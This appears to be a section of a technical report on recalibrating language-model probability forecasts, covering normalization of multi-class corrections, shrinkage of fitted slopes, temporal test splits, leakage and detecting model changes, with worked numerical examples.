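
A curve fitted to single questions can make a coherent set of probabilities incoherent. Suppose a model gives five candidates probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which sum to 100%. Claude's fitted curve changes these to 38%, 33%, 25%, 21% and 15%, which sum to 132%. The slope of √3 changes them to 33%, 19%, 5%, 2% and 1%, which sum to 59% before rounding. Both corrections treat each candidate as a separate yes-or-no question, so the increases and reductions need not cancel out.

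Dividing by the new sum makes the probabilities add up to 100% again but changes the correction. The last candidate's 15.4% falls to 11.6%, even though 15.4% was the curve's estimate of how often events forecast at 5% happen. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020) raises this objection to correcting each class of an image classifier separately and then renormalizing, and recommends not renormalizing. That can work for someone who is insuring against one candidate's victory and needs only that probability, but someone dividing a budget among all five needs probabilities that add up to 100%. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, adds that correcting each class separately may distort the ratios between the classes' probabilities.

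Both problems are smaller if the fit accounts for the division from the start. Goto and colleagues' betting regression does this by raising every forecast to one fitted exponent and then dividing by the sum. To fit the exponent, the user collects past sets in which exactly one listed outcome happened and finds the value that gives those outcomes the lowest average log score.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a hedging model's forecasts for five candidates sum to 1.23. The best exponent for sets of forecasts like this one is about 1.6.

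| True chance | Stated | Power method | Fitted exponent of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63.8% | 58.3% | 70.3% |
| 15% | 23.9% | 18.0% | 14.6% |
| 8% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

Unlike the power method, the fitted exponent raises the favorite while lowering the others. The fit is nearly perfect because the example's hedging is regular, and real forecasts will fit less neatly. The exponent will also be uncertain, because each set of five candidates has only one winner. With 100 past sets like this one, its standard error would be about 0.16. Exponents of 1.3 and 1.9 would both be plausible, and they would give the last candidate probabilities of 3.4% and 1.1%, respectively.

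A single exponent can't correct an error specific to one kind of outcome, such as its underestimate of draws in football. If "no change" appears in every set and happens more often than the corrected forecasts imply, the user can raise its forecast to the exponent as usual, then multiply the result by a second fitted number before dividing by the set's total.

Isotonic regression is harder to combine with normalization. Arad and Rosset (2025) note in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* that fitting isotonic regression to each class separately has given worse results than methods with a fixed formula. Their versions, which include normalization in the fit, consistently improved log scores and calibration error for text and image classifiers.

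For a pair of opposites, the user can correct the probability of "yes" and subtract the result from 100% to get the probability of "no". If the curve has a nonzero intercept, correcting the two separately gives probabilities that don't sum to 100%. For example, Claude's curve turns 5% and 95% into 15% and 76%, which sum to 91%.

### Preparing the data and restraining the fit

A forecast log may contain default values from failed runs. Murphy left out early results for the model Kimi K2.5 because one version of the agent submitted a forecast on only 6.2% of market questions, and failed runs defaulted to 0.5. A curve fitted to such a log would mostly describe how often events happen when the software fails. An unexpected cluster at exactly 50% can indicate these defaults, and removing them before fitting avoids the problem.

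The limit that replaces stated probabilities of 0 and 1 also affects the corrected forecasts. Claude's curve corrects a stated 0% to 2.6% if the user first replaces it with 0.1%, and to 7.6% if the user replaces it with 1%. Tiwari and colleagues used a limit of one in a million for their log scores, so an event that happens after a forecast of 0% adds a penalty of 13.8 nats. In a test of 300 forecasts, one such event would worsen the average by 0.046, almost as much as the fitted curve improved Claude's score. If one or two events account for most of the difference between two log scores, the comparison depends on the limit.

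With enough data, a better method is to put events the model gave a probability of exactly zero in a separate group and estimate directly how often they happen. If *k* of *n* such events happened, (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1) is a standard estimate that never reaches zero. If none of 40 happened, it gives 1.2%.

Small samples often produce extreme slopes, so the user should pull the fitted slope toward 1, the value that leaves forecasts unchanged apart from any intercept. One simple rule is

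slope used = *w* × (fitted slope) + (1−*w*), with *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + SE²)

Here SE is the fitted slope's standard error and *s* is the user's guess at how far such slopes typically lie from 1. With *s* at 0.5, Claude's slope of 0.48 rises only slightly, to 0.50. If the same slope had come from only 30 similar forecasts, its standard error would be about 0.29 and the rule would raise it to 0.61. The same rule can pull the intercept toward 0.

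Many logistic regression packages apply a default penalty that may pull the slope in the wrong direction, toward 0, which moves every corrected forecast toward the overall frequency. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* made this penalty negligible. To pull the slope toward 1 instead, the user can enter the stated log-odds as a fixed term and penalize only the departure from it.

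Separate offsets for each source also need a penalty. Suppose a model gives 10% to 100 questions from each of two sources, and 2 events from one source and 18 from the other happen. The combined frequency is 10%, so the forecasts look calibrated unless each source is checked separately. Murphy's penalty is the sum of the squared offsets. If the shared curve leaves 10% unchanged, the penalized offsets move the forecasts for the two sources to 4.0% and 16.8%, not all the way to 2% and 18%. With ten times as many questions and the same frequencies, the 4.0% would become 2.3%. Murphy used a penalty weight of 1 throughout and found that the results changed little when the weight was several times larger or smaller.

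### Testing on later questions

A fair test of a correction uses questions asked after the outcomes in the fitting data were known. A random split is too easy a test. In the study of time-series models, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error by 67% when the fitting data came from randomly chosen periods, but by only 37% when they came from the past. Users always have to fit a correction to past data, so if it does much better on a random split than on later questions, only the result on later questions indicates how well it will work in future.

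Splitting questions by forecast date can still leak later information into training, because some outcomes arrive long after the forecast. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that trains on who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by fitting only on questions that had resolved before March 1, 2026. They chose settings on questions that were released from that date to late April and had resolved before May 10, then tested on questions released from May 10 to July 5.

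All versions of a question should be on the same side of the split. Murphy's test set has 400 question-date combinations but only 355 different questions, many of which resolve at several dates.

The main result should be the difference in log score between the corrected and uncorrected forecasts for the same questions. Some questions are much harder than others. In Murphy's data, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between methods for 2.7%. Comparing the two forecasts question by question removes most of the variation between questions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tests whether recalibrated language-model judges remain calibrated on new kinds of task. It ranks the log and Brier scores above binned calibration error because a constant forecast can have a low calibration error.

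A constant forecast is also a useful baseline when nearly all the events turn out the same way. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had four language models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Under one definition of completion, 94.1% of the trials were, and no model's original forecasts beat the constant's Brier score of 0.057. After Platt scaling, all four models beat it, with scores between 0.041 and 0.055. The constant beat one model's original forecasts under that definition but not under another, so the user should settle the definition of an outcome before fitting a curve to it.

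Confidence intervals should allow for uncertainty in the curve as well as in the test questions, so a user who resamples whole groups of related questions should refit the curve to each draw before scoring it. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) refitted its corrections this way. For one model and task, correction reduced the calibration error from 0.296 to 0.037, but the confidence interval for the corrected error ran from 0.042 to 0.117. The original fit therefore had a lower error than nearly all the refits, partly because calibration error can't be negative and the extra noise in each draw tends to raise it. Several fits also stopped at the highest temperature allowed (the lowest slope), which usually means the model's confidence contained little information.

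Even a careful test can be inconclusive. Tiwari and colleagues set aside 1,173 questions from a later period to check their combination of model forecasts and outside forecasts. The Brier score improved by 0.0023, nearly the same as the 0.0025 they had found on the 4,974 earlier questions. But the interval for the later period ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the test did not rule out zero improvement. A user can keep such a correction if it is small and easy to reverse, but this result does not justify making it stronger.

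The average score can improve while the forecasts in the tails get worse, so the user should also count how many of the events in those forecasts happen. Suppose a test contains 200 forecasts corrected to 5% and 200 corrected to 95%. If the correction is right, about 10 of the events in the low group should happen, and about 190 in the high group. The table shows how different errors would change these counts.

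| Events in the low group | Events in the high group | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | The slope is too steep |
| 4 | 196 | The slope is too shallow |
| 5 | 181 | Events are rarer than in the fitting data, so the intercept is too high |
| 10 | 170 | The two ends need different slopes |

Chance alone would usually produce between 4 and 16 events in the low group and between 184 and 196 in the high group. The 5 events in the third row would therefore be weak evidence without the 181 events in the high group. When the slope is too shallow, each count is at the edge of its range, but the two counts together are strong evidence because only 8 unlikely outcomes occurred when the forecasts implied 20.

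A negative slope suggests a problem with the data. The fit used for Claude gives a slope of −0.16 for GPT-5.2-XHigh's numbers on KalshiBench, with a standard error of 0.10. Taken literally, this slope means an event becomes less likely as the model's number for it rises. The ambiguous prompt is a more plausible cause, so the user should correct the records instead of applying the curve.

### Refitting after a change

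A new model or prompt can make an old correction curve wrong, and the user may not know about the change. Between the two rounds of forecasts in the study of cancer trials, the name that had identified one Gemini model came to refer to another, Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a log that recorded only the name would not have shown the change.

The user can look for such changes without waiting for outcomes by asking the same 50 or more questions at regular intervals, with the same news articles attached. A shift in the average log-odds, or in the share of forecasts below 10%, suggests that the old curve no longer fits. Individual answers are too noisy to show this. DeepSeek's forecasts for the same trials had a correlation of only 0.60 to 0.67 between the two collections.

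After the model changes, the user could refit the correction immediately by asking the new model questions that have already resolved, but this works only if the model did not learn the answers in training. Tiwari and colleagues required a gap of at least 31 days between a model's stated knowledge cutoff and the forecast date, and acknowledged that this could not rule out leaks. If too few old questions meet that requirement, the user should return to uncorrected forecasts until enough new questions have resolved.
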